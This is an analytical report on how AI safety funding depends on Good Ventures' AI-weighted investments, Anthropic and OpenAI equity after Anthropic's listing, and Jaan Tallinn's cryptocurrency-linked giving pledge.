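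Swings of that size suggest that the fund does more than buy and hold shares. iter.ca's *What is Value Aligned Research Advisors?*, a personal blog post, examines VARA's filings from a time when it managed about $9.9 billion. The three largest positions were call options on Nvidia, TSMC and Alphabet. A call option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and it can multiply an investor's gains if the shares rise or become worthless if they don't. VARA also held put options, which gain value when a share falls, and invested in many cryptocurrency-mining companies whose data centres could be converted for AI. Its brochure lists "Artificial Intelligence takeover attempts" as a risk to its investments.

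The fees prove that the foundation was a client of VARA in the year to June 2023, but whether it still had money there in July 2026 is uncertain. If it did, its exposure to AI could be much larger than the 2023 list implies, since a fund that lost 44% in a month is far more volatile than a portfolio of Nvidia and Microsoft shares.

### From donated shares to AI shares

The money for the AI shares probably came largely from Meta. In the year to June 2023, the foundation received $1.91 billion in gifts and sold $2.01 billion of publicly traded securities. Those securities had a tax cost of $235 million, so the taxable gain was $1.78 billion. In the foundation's own accounts, though, the gain on everything it sold that year was only $7.4 million.

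The two gains differ because they start from different prices. For tax purposes, a foundation uses the donor's original cost, which is close to zero for a founder's shares. In its accounts, it records donated shares at their market price when it receives them. Suppose a share that cost Moskovitz nothing was worth $200 on the day he gave it away, and the foundation sold it for $201. The taxable gain would be $201 and the accounting gain $1.

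An accounting gain of 0.3% of the proceeds therefore suggests that the foundation sold most of the donated shares soon after they arrived, before the price could move much. The foundation had also owned only $881 million of shares a year earlier, so it can't have held most of what it sold for very long. The tax rules encourage this cheap route to diversification. The foundation owed about $25 million in tax on the $1.78 billion gain, while Moskovitz would have owed around $660 million if he had sold the shares himself.

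The list of sales doesn't name any companies. The stock was probably Meta, because Moskovitz's only other large known holding was Asana. A $1.91 billion gift would have required more than 80 million Asana shares at June 2023 prices, and he evidently still has those shares.

Most of the gift probably arrived in the first half of 2023, because the return shows that the foundation's securities averaged $1.87 billion over the year but stood at $3.14 billion at the end. Meta traded between about $125 and $290 a share in those months. If the whole gift was in Meta shares, it contained between 6.6 million and 15.3 million shares, or 40% to 94% of the block of 16.3 million Class B shares that Moskovitz had in 2022. A gift of that size would help explain why almost none of his shares were still Class B by the end of 2023. It would also make it unlikely that he still owns the whole block, unless he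 gave away Class A shares that he had never had to report.

The foundation's shareholdings grew by $1.53 billion that year, and the AI companies in the table made up most of the list by the end of it. So the couple seem to have swapped a large position in one technology company for a range of investments weighted heavily towards AI. This greatly reduced the damage that bad news about Meta alone could do to grants, but did much less to protect them from a general fall in technology shares. Meta is also one of Nvidia's biggest customers.

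### The limit on business holdings

US law restricts how much of one business a private foundation can own, to stop families from using tax-exempt foundations to control companies. A foundation and its insiders (its large donors, its managers and their families) can usually own up to 20% of a company's voting shares between them, or 35% if unrelated people control the company. Because Moskovitz already owns more than half of Asana, the foundation's own stake in it is limited to 2%.

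The tax authority can extend the five-year deadline for disposing of excess donated shares by another five years if the gift was unusually large or complicated. A foundation that misses the deadline owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess shares, and a further 200% if it still doesn't dispose of them.

The foundation's list shows $38 million of Asana shares in June 2023. If these were the same 1.7 million shares that Asana attributed to the foundation in 2026, they were worth only about $16 million in summer 2026. The 1.7 million shares make up 0.7% of the company, which leaves room for the foundation to hold about 3 million more, worth less than $30 million.

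The rule has no practical effect for Meta because Moskovitz's last known stake was far below 20% of the votes. The foundation could legally have kept every Meta share he gave it, but it chose to sell.

The rule also doesn't limit how much of its own money a foundation can put into one company. In June 2023, Good Ventures' Nvidia shares were about 0.03% of the company but almost 5% of the foundation's assets. A separate law penalises investments so reckless that they endanger a foundation's charitable work, and Good Ventures stated that it had made none.

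The foundation reported owning more than 2% of at least one business, but no stake above the legal limit. The business was probably private, because none of the foundation's stakes in publicly traded companies came close to 2%. Its shares include $89 million of Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, $27 million of the diagnostics company Sherlock Biosciences and $27 million of the nuclear fusion company Helion Energy. These three holdings make the portfolio a little less dependent on AI, but they would be hard to sell quickly.

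### Holdings the return doesn't reveal

The foundation had $1.37 billion in private equity, hedge funds and venture capital in June 2023, but the return doesn't list the underlying companies. Some of this money was probably in AI too, since such funds invest heavily in technology. The foundation's total exposure to AI could have ranged from 25% of assets, if the sixteen companies were all of it, to just under half, if all the fund money was in AI as well. Both extremes are implausible, and about 30% is a reasonable guess for that date.

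The $62 million labelled "hedging" could lower the real exposure. If it consisted of put options on technology shares, it might have protected holdings worth many times that amount, because an option usually costs much less than the shares it covers. But it could equally have hedged against changes in interest rates or currencies.

Later tax returns may show less about the foundation's AI exposure, even if that exposure has grown. The 2023 return lists VARA's holdings individually because the foundation owned those shares directly. If the foundation has since moved money into the hedge fund that VARA launched in 2025, the shares and options in that fund would be reported only as part of a single total for hedge funds.

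The foundation's assets may also overlap with the couple's own. The return lists Tuna, Moskovitz and a third director, Divesh Makan, as owning at least 10% of a business or partnership in which the foundation also owns at least 10%. Makan co-founded ICONIQ Capital, which invests for wealthy technology families, so this may well be an investment partnership shared by the couple and the foundation. If so, some losses would affect both at once, and the couple would be less able to make up for a fall in the foundation's assets with new gifts.

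## How much safety money now rests on shares in Anthropic and OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation's estimated $250 million is the only large item in AI safety funding for 2026 that visibly comes from a stake in an AI company. It makes up about 14% of the $1.85 billion that Manifund's figures imply for the year. Some grants from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Anthropic's staff may also draw on Anthropic shares, but no public record shows which ones do.

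Far more money may follow. Anthropic's co-founders, the OpenAI Foundation and a new Anthropic-owned fund hold or have promised shares worth about $400 billion for charitable or public purposes. They have set aside almost none of this for AI safety and have turned very little of it into cash.

### Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began in 2021, when a group of OpenAI employees left because they doubted that OpenAI was developing AI for the good of humanity. In May of that year, it raised $124 million in its first large funding round, which Tallinn led and Moskovitz joined. Moskovitz later attended board meetings as a non-voting observer. He had also donated to OpenAI in its early years, but donors don't receive shares.

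The couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the shares, according to a New York Times article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. If it was the Good Ventures Foundation, the gift should appear in the foundation's tax return for the year to June 2025, but if it was another charity, outsiders may learn much less.

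The Times wrote only that the stake would now be worth billions. Coacci's figure of $500 million allows a rough estimate. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, around the time of the transfer, and at $183 billion that September, shortly before Coacci's article. The stake was therefore about 0.8% of the company if the $500 million dates from the transfer, or 0.3% if it dates from the autumn. At the $1.5 trillion listing value, those percentages would be worth about $12 billion and $4 billion. Both figures are too high because Anthropic has issued many new shares since then. If the new shares cut older holders' percentages by a quarter, which is a guess, the range is about $3 billion to $9 billion.

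At the top of that range, the unnamed nonprofit would have almost as much money as the Good Ventures Foundation. At the bottom, the stake would still be worth more than twice as much as Moskovitz's Asana shares.

### Tallinn's stake

The size of Tallinn's stake does not appear to be public. Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists him among the company's notable investors, alongside Sam Bankman-Fried, whose crypto exchange FTX later lost its Anthropic stake in bankruptcy. A 2026 news story, *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, names him as an early backer who could gain from the listing. Neither source gives the number of shares he owns or proves that he has kept all those he bought.

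The question can't be answered from Anthropic's listing documents either. A registration statement has to list only directors, officers and holders of more than 5%, according to Allocations, a company that administers investment funds. Five per cent of Anthropic's voting shares would be worth about $32 billion at the listing price, so Tallinn could own a stake worth billions of dollars without being listed.

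The best available estimate of Tallinn's stake is indirect. He led the 2021 funding round, and lead investors usually put in the most money, so he probably bought at least as many shares as Moskovitz did. If both men kept those shares and neither added much later, Tallinn's stake is also worth several billion dollars. These assumptions are too weak to support a more exact figure. The size of the stake matters a great deal for AI safety, because even $3 billion would pay for nearly sixty years of grants at the $51 million that his donations funded in 2024.

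### What the listing did and didn't pay out

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range it had planned. The total in *Anthropic raises $107.3bn in the biggest IPO ever* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes a private sale to other companies. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and ended the week below $89, still above the offering price. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) put the company's value at $1.6 trillion at that point.

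These valuations include more shares than currently exist. At $83 each, $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares, but MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) found 13.4 billion outstanding in the final prospectus. The larger count presumably includes options and other rights to future shares. The existing shares alone were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price. Any estimate of a charitable stake based on a percentage of the company therefore depends on which share count is used.

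Almost none of the money raised in Anthropic's IPO went to prospective donors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) calculates that existing shareholders received about $2 billion of the nearly $120 billion raised, including the underwriters' extra shares. Anthropic keeps about $117 billion and intends to spend much of it on computing. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported a week before the listing that the co-founders were selling $1.75 billion of stock, a little over 1% of their holdings.

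The buyers in the private sale add to the overlap with older safety money. They were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC. All except Broadcom were among the sixteen AI companies on the Good Ventures Foundation's list in June 2023, either directly or through a parent company. So was Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic. If the foundation still holds shares in these companies, bad news about Anthropic would hurt its investments even if it has never owned Anthropic shares.

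### The co-founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press valued that 80% at $112 billion at the listing price. Kanchwala reports in *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* that each owns roughly 240 million shares. Eighty per cent of their combined stakes is about 1.34 billion shares, which at $83 each also comes to about $112 billion.

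The pledges behind the $112 billion are not binding. A co-founder who changed his or her mind could keep the shares, and no charity could sue for them. Moskovitz and Tuna, by contrast, can no longer take back the money in the Good Ventures Foundation.

The co-founders don't appear to have reserved any of it for AI safety. They are obviously interested in the subject, but they have other interests too. Jared Kaplan, one of the seven, has recalled that when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were doctoral students, they spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good. People who ask that question often choose global health. The US Treasury secretary has said that at least one co-founder will soon donate to a government-backed savings programme for children.

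### Staff gifts and company matching

*Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the equity of about 5,300 employees at a reported $232 billion. The co-founders' shares are worth about $139 billion. If the total includes them, the other employees hold about $93 billion, an average of roughly $18 million each. Only the part that employees give away matters here, and nobody has published a figure for it.

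Anthropic adds its own shares to employees' gifts. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that a programme for early hires matched donations at three to one, and that roughly half of the staff take part in matching. An early employee who gave 100 shares would have sent 400 to charity, worth $33,200 at the listing price. The match quadruples both the gift and the amount exposed to Anthropic's share price. If the price halved before the charity sold, the 400 shares would be worth $16,600.

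The matching shares are Class N stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares have the same financial rights as ordinary shares but almost no votes, and they generally turn into ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A charity therefore loses nothing financially by receiving them instead of ordinary shares.

Donors have probably given away some of this money already. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic had recorded a large non-cash charity expense before the listing, which suggests it had already given or firmly promised a substantial number of shares. Anthropic also works with Daffy, a provider of donor-advised funds, and a gift to such a fund is irrevocable. These gifts are more dependable than the co-founders' pledge, but they are harder to trace, and the donors can wait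 years before recommending a grant.

### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced that the company would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approved. At the listing price, 5% is worth $75 billion on the larger share count and $55 billion on the smaller one. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If the value rises by 50% and the board adds the full 2%, the fund will own 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so its stake will be worth 2.1 times what it was.

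The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the 5% rule for private foundations doesn't apply. Anthropic has suggested that it might make large donations to nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, and its main example was AI's effect on workers.

Anthropic says it keeps AI safety research inside the company because the research has commercial as well as public value. The fund could still support outside safety groups, but the plan doesn't require it to, so forecasts of safety funding shouldn't include its $55–75 billion yet.

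### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and appoints its board. Olson puts the foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion "based on the company's current valuation", but that figure is out of date because it implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. Ruwitch (2026) reported that OpenAI put its own value at $852 billion in March 2026, after a funding round. If the foundation still owned 26% after that round, its stake would be worth about $222 billion.

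OpenAI announced in October 2025 that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" together. Of the two, resilience is the one that overlaps with AI safety. Manifund estimates that the foundation will spend $250 million on resilience in 2026, which is 1% of that commitment and about 0.1% of the foundation's stake in OpenAI. That would still make it the second-largest funder on Manifund's list, which shows how small the field is compared with these companies.

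The foundation's wealth is also harder to turn into grants because OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly. In October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, an industry newsletter, that OpenAI would probably go public in 2027.

| Holder or promise | Size of stake | Value | How firm is it? | Set aside for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit with Moskovitz and Tuna's shares | Not public | Estimate: $3–9bn | Already given | None known |
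| Tallinn | Not public | Estimate: several billion dollars | Personal wealth, if he has kept it | None known |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of about 1.68bn shares | $112bn | Non-binding pledge | None known |
| Anthropic's other staff | Not public | Unknown part of $93–232bn | Some given, most not | No total known |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% | $55–75bn | Subject to stockholder approval | None |
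| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $222bn | Already owned | About $250m in 2026, including biological and cyber defence |

The table values Anthropic at its listing price and OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation.

### The forecast of $40 billion a year

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan notes that Berger presented this as a modelled projection, conditional on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Only one has gone public. The Associated Press cites a similar figure of at least $37 billion from a May blog post by Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe. She counted "intended philanthropy", some of which may never reach charities. Both forecasts also depend on largely the same fortunes, so their agreement adds little confidence in either.

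The forecast of $40 billion a year seems optimistic for the next few years. The co-founders' pledge, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation's stake total about $409 billion, using the higher value for the fund, so donors would have to give away almost 10% of that each year. Moskovitz and Tuna, who are unusually committed donors, gave $800 million through Coefficient in 2025, about 4% of their personal and foundation wealth combined. At that rate, $409 billion would produce about $16 billion a year. Even if staff promised another $100 billion, donors would still have to give away about 8% a year to reach $40 billion.

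Past giving by technology executives also suggests a lower figure. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few of them had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to act with more urgency than earlier generations did, because they see extreme danger and great promise in the technology. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, says AI donors are already giving, although his company benefits when they do.

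How much of the money will reach AI safety is even less certain. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes charities in other neglected fields, such as wild animal welfare, that are preparing for gifts from the same people. In July, Coefficient announced that it was raising its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, to $1 billion because it expected much more money for that kind of work. About a third of Coefficient's own giving went to AI safety in 2025. If the new donors gave the same share, $40 billion a year would include about $13 billion for AI safety, seven times what funders expect to give in 2026. If they gave 5%, the field would get $2 billion, which would still double its budget. AI safety groups therefore have good reason to prepare for growth even if the forecast is much too high.

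### When the shares become available

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. MarketWatch sets out the first releases from the final prospectus:

| Date | Shares released, up to | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of trading, November 2026 | 315m | $26bn |
| 15 December 2026 | 303m | $25bn |
| 5 January 2027 | 303m | $25bn |
| 19 January 2027 | 353m | $29bn |
| 2 February 2027 | 353m | $29bn |
| Second full trading day after Anthropic reports its 2026 results | 1.7bn | $141bn |

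Further releases follow each earnings report, roughly two weeks apart, and after about a year every holder can sell. The December to February releases include Class N shares as well as ordinary ones, so business partners and investors with no charitable plans may own much of the stock.

The first release was for current and former staff, consultants, and directors and officers other than the co-founders. Anyone who sold then has a tax reason to give by 31 December, because a gift made this year can offset part of this year's gain. A burst of staff donations in December is quite likely. Larger gifts will probably have to wait, because the lock-up stops many employees from selling or giving away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to the Associated Press.

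Donors who wait to sell lose money if the price falls. Pau's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* gives the example of Cerebras, an AI chipmaker whose shares fell sharply in the six months after its listing, which hurt staff who had held on. Anthropic's lockup releases could also push the price down. By 2 February, the number of shares available to trade could rise from 1.1 billion to about 2.75 billion, and the next release adds another 1.7 billion. Donors who all sell at the first opportunity would be competing with one another and with other investors.

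### A pledge fixed in shares

The co-founders promised a percentage of their equity, so the value of the pledge changes with the share price. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each still owns 240 million shares and gives away 192 million of them.

| | Listing value | Half | A fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Anthropic | $1.5tn | $750bn | $300bn |
| Share price | $83.00 | $41.50 | $16.60 |
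| One co-founder gives | $15.9bn | $8.0bn | $3.2bn |
| One co-founder keeps | $4.0bn | $2.0bn | $0.8bn |
| All seven give | $112bn | $56bn | $22bn |

A co-founder who pledges shares can keep the promise however low the price goes, but charities bear the risk of a fall. If the co-founder had instead promised a fixed $15.9 billion, a fall of just over 20% would leave their entire stake worth less than the amount promised.

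Both of the lower values are plausible. Dina (2026) mentions in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* that investors were offering to value Anthropic at $800 billion as recently as April, so losing half the listing value would roughly undo seven months of gains. A fall to $300 billion would mean heavy losses for anyone who bought at the listing, but Anthropic would still be worth more than it was in September 2025. Charities that plan around $112 billion are treating a very recent price as normal.

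### Can AI companies' critics depend on AI shares?

Stan objects that money for outside scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If investors lose faith in AI, the groups that test models and investigate accidents could lose funding at the same time as the companies they watch. The models would still be in use, and a company short of cash might be tempted to cut its own safety work first.

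Mission hedging is a reasonable answer to this part of the criticism, but it works only if shares fall because the technology has turned out to be less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than investors thought. Shares could instead fall because interest rates rise or because companies have borrowed too much to build data centres, and the hedge would then fail.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious worry, and they exist even when prices are rising. Suppose a safety group found a dangerous flaw in Claude, and Anthropic's shares fell by 10%. The co-founders' pledge would fall in value by about $11 billion, roughly 300 times Redwood Research's $36 million grant from Coefficient. Even if no donor threatened anyone, researchers who hoped for a grant from Anthropic's founders could work out which findings would be unwelcome. They might also find it easier to publish bad news about OpenAI,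 since it could help Anthropic win customers.

Groups that campaign for slower AI development face the problem most directly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's plan as depending on AI that speeds up its own development, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A successful campaign to slow that work would threaten the growth investors have paid for. He also argues that the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

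The older money created less of this problem. Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008, and few people worry that AI safety researchers will go easy on his next company, Asana. Anthropic's co-founders, however, still run the company. Zinner explains that a special share gives them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, while a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. The trust can check how the founders run the company, but it has no say over their personal donations. The Public Benefit Fund would create an even clearer conflict of interest, because an evaluator that took its money would be funded by a company it might have to criticise.

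Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their stake to a nonprofit only partly addresses this concern. They can't get richer by selling the shares, which removes the simplest motive for protecting the company. But when Anthropic does well, the nonprofit still has more to give and its future grantees stand to receive more. The transfer is also less reassuring because outsiders can't check who controls the nonprofit, whether it plans to sell or which organisations it funds. A safety group might not even know that its grant came from Anthropic shares.

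Moskovitz's public criticism of Anthropic is better evidence, and it counts strongly against the idea that a donor with an indirect stake in the company must stay quiet. On the day Anthropic went public, when its reputation with investors mattered most, he told The New York Times that "A.I. is moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing". His chosen charity held billions of dollars of Anthropic stock at the time.

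It is much weaker evidence about the new donors. Moskovitz has other wealth and no longer stands to gain personally from the stake, while the co-founders work at the company and have nearly all of their known wealth in it. Speaking out also cost the nonprofit little, if anything, since the shares opened more than a third above their offering price that day. A stronger test would be whether groups with Anthropic-linked funding publish findings that seriously damage the company, and whether they get their next grant.

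Having many donors would reduce some of these risks. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he expects midsize donors to matter more. Several hundred employees making separate decisions are much less likely than one foundation to cut off a critic all at once. But they would not protect against a fall in the share price, because they would all have been paid in the same stock.

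Only selling the shares reliably protects a charity against that fall. The Good Ventures Foundation appears to have sold most of its donated Meta shares soon after receiving them, and charities with Anthropic shares could do the same as the lock-ups end. A charity that keeps its shares once it is free to sell them is choosing to bet on the company. If it also funds the company's critics, it should at least tell them that it holds the shares.

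## How is Jaan Tallinn's giving tied to cryptocurrency?

In 2020 Jaan Tallinn said he kept most of his personal wealth in cryptocurrency. He also promised to give away at least 20,000 times the year's lowest ether price each year from 2020 to 2024. He gave more than that minimum in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024. But his giving didn't track ether's price closely. It roughly doubled between 2021 and 2023, although ether ended 2023 well below its price at the end of 2021.

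### From Skype to coins

Tallinn helped build Skype and put the money he made from it into start-ups, partly through his investment company, Metaplanet Holdings. Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported that most of Tallinn's personal wealth was by then in cryptocurrency. Tallinn mentioned this to explain why he had made a donation in cryptocurrency, which spared him the capital gains tax on selling it first.

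Tallinn held some of his start-up shares through his company, Metaplanet, which owned just under 9% of Faculty, a London AI company. His "personal" wealth may not include those shares, so cryptocurrency could have been most of it but less than half of everything he controlled.

That statement is now six years old. Tallinn's yearly philanthropy reports give the amounts he donated, but not how many coins he owns, how they are split between bitcoin and ether, or whether he has sold any. He is a private investor, so there is no equivalent of the tax return that lists the Good Ventures Foundation's shares.

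Published estimates of Tallinn's net worth vary widely. Kahn cited another business publication's figure of $900 million for 2019. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, puts his wealth at $3 billion to more than $10 billion, including $2–6 billion or more in Anthropic shares.

Cryptocurrency may or may not still be the largest part of Tallinn's fortune. If half of the $900 million was in coins in November 2020 and he sold none of them, a rough calculation puts their value at the end of 2024 at about $2.6 billion if they were all bitcoin, or $3.2 billion if they were all ether. Both figures fall within Longterm Wiki's range for the Anthropic stake. The starting amount is a guess, so the calculation can't settle whether his coins or his Anthropic stake is worth more, but it does show that his fortune today can't safely be called "mostly crypto".

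### Gifts made in coins

The donation that Tallinn was explaining to Kahn went to Faculty for research on making AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. He gave the company 350 ether in January 2018, when they were worth about $434,000. In March 2020 he added 50 bitcoins, then worth about $316,000. Pratty (2020), in *Skype cofounder gifts cryptocurrency to AI startup Faculty*, put the total at $750,000 and noted that rising prices had since increased its value.

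The ether was much more volatile than that total suggests. Tallinn's 350 coins were worth about $1,240 each when Faculty received them. At ether's 2020 low of about $110, they would have been worth less than $40,000 in total. An organisation that had kept the coins and hired researchers based on their original value would have lost nine tenths of the money.

Faculty sold some of its ether in the year to March 2020. Its accounts record the amount as about $144,000, which is probably the coins' value when Faculty received them, not their sale price. Ether stayed below $400 throughout that year, so even all 350 coins would have sold for less than $140,000. If so, Faculty sold about a third of the 350.

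The accounts also treated the coins as an intangible asset, so Faculty had to record a loss if their price fell significantly but couldn't record a gain if it rose. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Kahn that the company's accountants had to find someone else who knew how to account for cryptocurrency. A small charity might reasonably prefer to receive dollars.

Faculty is an unusual grantee because it is a business in which Tallinn had already invested. SFF, the programme that handles much of his giving, announces its grants in dollars, so its grantees don't have this problem, whether or not Tallinn sells coins to pay them.

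### How the pledge worked

Tallinn, in *Jaan Tallinn’s Philanthropic Pledge*, made "a concrete commitment for 2020-2024". His later overviews spell out the formula. For 2024, for example, he gave his commitment as $42 million, or "20k times $2100.00 — the minimum price of ETH in 2024" (ETH is the trading symbol for ether). So the rule was:

Minimum giving for the year = 20,000 × the lowest ether price that year

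The pledge covered what Tallinn calls endpoint grants, which go to organisations that do the work themselves rather than pass the money on. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 Philanthropy Overview* notes that his $22 million total included $1.9 million for groups that pass money on, and that some of this amount probably shouldn't count. Without the $1.9 million, he would still have been well above the minimum.

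| Year | Lowest ether price | Minimum | Given | Given as a multiple of the minimum | Ether price at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about $110 | about $2.2m | $4.3m | about 2 | about $740 |
| 2021 | $718.11 | $14.4m | $22m | 1.5 | about $3,700 |
| 2022 | about $900 | about $18m | $18.1m through SFF, from all its donors | not comparable | about $1,200 |
| 2023 | $1,190.03 | $23.8m | $43.2m | 1.8 | about $2,300 |
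| 2024 | $2,100.00 | $42.0m | $51m | 1.2 | about $3,300 |

Tallinn reported the amounts given in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024, and the lowest prices for 2021, 2023 and 2024. The lowest price for 2020 is inferred from *Jaan Tallinn's 2020 Philanthropy Overview*, where he wrote that he had exceeded his minimum by about two times. The $44 million headline figure in *Jaan Tallinn's 2023 Philanthropy Overview* includes software development and administration, so the table uses the lower figure that excludes them. The 2022 low and the year-end prices are approximate market prices.

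The 2022 amount is the least reliable number in the table. It is the total of SFF's two rounds that year, so it leaves out anything Tallinn gave elsewhere and may include other people's money. In 2020, SFF's rounds distributed $5.4 million while Tallinn gave $4.3 million in total, so other donors probably funded some of that year's grants.

### What the formula did to the minimum

The minimum Tallinn had promised to give was proportional to ether's lowest price of the year. If ether had even briefly fallen to $1,050 in 2024 instead of $2,100, the minimum would have been $21 million instead of $42 million. He could still have given $51 million, but $30 million of that would have been above the minimum, rather than the actual $9 million.

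The minimum depended on ether's lowest price of the year, so it could only fall as the year went on. Ether began 2022 at about $3,700, which would have implied a minimum of $74 million if the price had never dropped below that level. By the end of the year, the minimum was about $18 million. A grantee reading the pledge in January could therefore have worked out only the upper limit of what Tallinn would be obliged to give.

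In a rising market, the formula also lagged ether's price by about a year. Ether's low for 2021 was close to its price at the end of 2020, and its low for 2023 was close to its price at the end of 2022. Most of the 2021 boom therefore could not raise the minimum for 2021. It could have raised the minimum for 2022, but ether crashed first. At the peak in November 2021, 20,000 ether were worth more than $90 million, and every year's minimum was less than half of that.

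The design protected Tallinn from promising more than he could pay. Someone with 100,000 ether could have met all five minimums from those coins alone, whatever happened to the price, because selling at a year's lowest price would use 20,000 coins and selling at any other time would use fewer. A fixed promise of $42 million a year would have been much riskier for him, because at $110 a coin, a single year's payment would have taken over 380,000 ether.

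Anthropic's co-founders have similarly pledged a percentage of their shares. But their charities would benefit fully from any rise in the share price before the gift, while Tallinn's formula used the lowest ether price of each year. His minimums totaled about $100 million over the five years. The same 100,000 ether would have been worth about $330 million at the end of 2024.

### Did his giving follow the price?

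Tallinn's giving seems to have risen with the cryptocurrency's yearly low price. The low was about 19 times as high in 2024 as in 2020, and his giving was about 12 times as high. In the four years with figures of his own, he always gave more when the low was higher.

Tallinn's giving did not closely follow year-end ether prices. Ether fell by more than a third between the end of 2021 and the end of 2023, yet his giving rose from $22 million to $43.2 million. In 2024 ether gained more than 40%, but his giving grew by only 18%. This suggests he was not adjusting his grants to the current value of his coins.

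The pledge can't explain much of the growth either, because he gave far more than it required, exceeding it by $19 million in 2023. He also had other reasons to give more. When asked about priorities after publishing his 2023 results, Tallinn said the most important thing was to quickly slow down what he called the extinction race. SFF was also better able to handle large sums by then. Four observations, all on a rising trend, are not enough to separate these causes from the effect of his growing wealth.

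One statement by Tallinn directly suggests that the price of ether affected his plans. In April 2022 he mentioned a substantial charitable project that he had left out of his 2021 total. He expected to report it later "if ETH price holds", because SFF's process alone couldn't handle such an amount. He was probably preparing for a large minimum under his pledge. Ether hadn't dropped below about $2,200 that year, so the pledge stood at around $44 million, more than twice what SFF had distributed in 2021. By June the price had fallen to about $900, and he no longer had to plan for an amount too large for SFF's process.

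The ether price therefore probably influenced Tallinn's giving mainly through his long-run wealth and how much he thought he would have to give. It doesn't seem to have set the yearly amount. That is somewhat reassuring for grantees, but the best test of the pledge would have been a year in which the formula allowed him to give less than the year before. This never happened, because ether's yearly low rose every year from 2020 to 2024, even in 2022.

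### After the pledge

The pledge ended with 2024, and Tallinn didn't announce a new formula in that year's overview. He wrote that his philanthropy would continue, and that he had already made over $4 million of grants in the first quarter of 2025 and pledged at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round. When a reader asked whether he had a plan for giving the money away before advanced AI arrives, Tallinn said he didn't, because his expectations about timing were too uncertain. He added that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wasn't obvious to him what to spend it on.

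Grantees can plan around a promise of $10 million more easily than one set as a multiple of the ether price, but the amount was less than a quarter of the 2024 minimum and covered only one round. SFF ended up recommending $34.3 million of grants from Tallinn in that round, more than three times the promised amount.

Under the old formula, the minimum would have fallen for the first time in 2025. Ether dropped to about $1,400 that April, which would have put the minimum at $28 million, a third less than in 2024. The SFF recommendations exceeded that, but $9.7 million of them were pledges to match other people's donations. The rest came to $24.6 million, so whether Tallinn would have met the old minimum depends on how much of the matching money grantees claimed and how much he gave outside SFF.

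### How the money reaches grantees

Before SFF took over, BERI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, made grants to charities from Tallinn's donations. SFF's process takes six to eight months and starts with a small advance called a Speculation Grant. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses who can approve these advances. One of them, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, wrote in *Win a Scott Aaronson Speculation Grant!* (2022) that Tallinn was giving him $200,000 to distribute. An applicant that receives an advance is guaranteed a place in the main evaluation.

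Evaluators then estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation. The first $100,000 might pay for a lab's only engineer, for instance, while the next $100,000 might pay for a nicer office. Tallinn makes similar estimates of how much he wants to rely on each evaluator. Software uses these estimates to simulate different ways of dividing the money.

The size of a funding round is easy to change late because the evaluators have already judged what more or less money would achieve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) used the same evaluations to recommend grants beyond those Tallinn was funding, in the hope that other donors would fund them.

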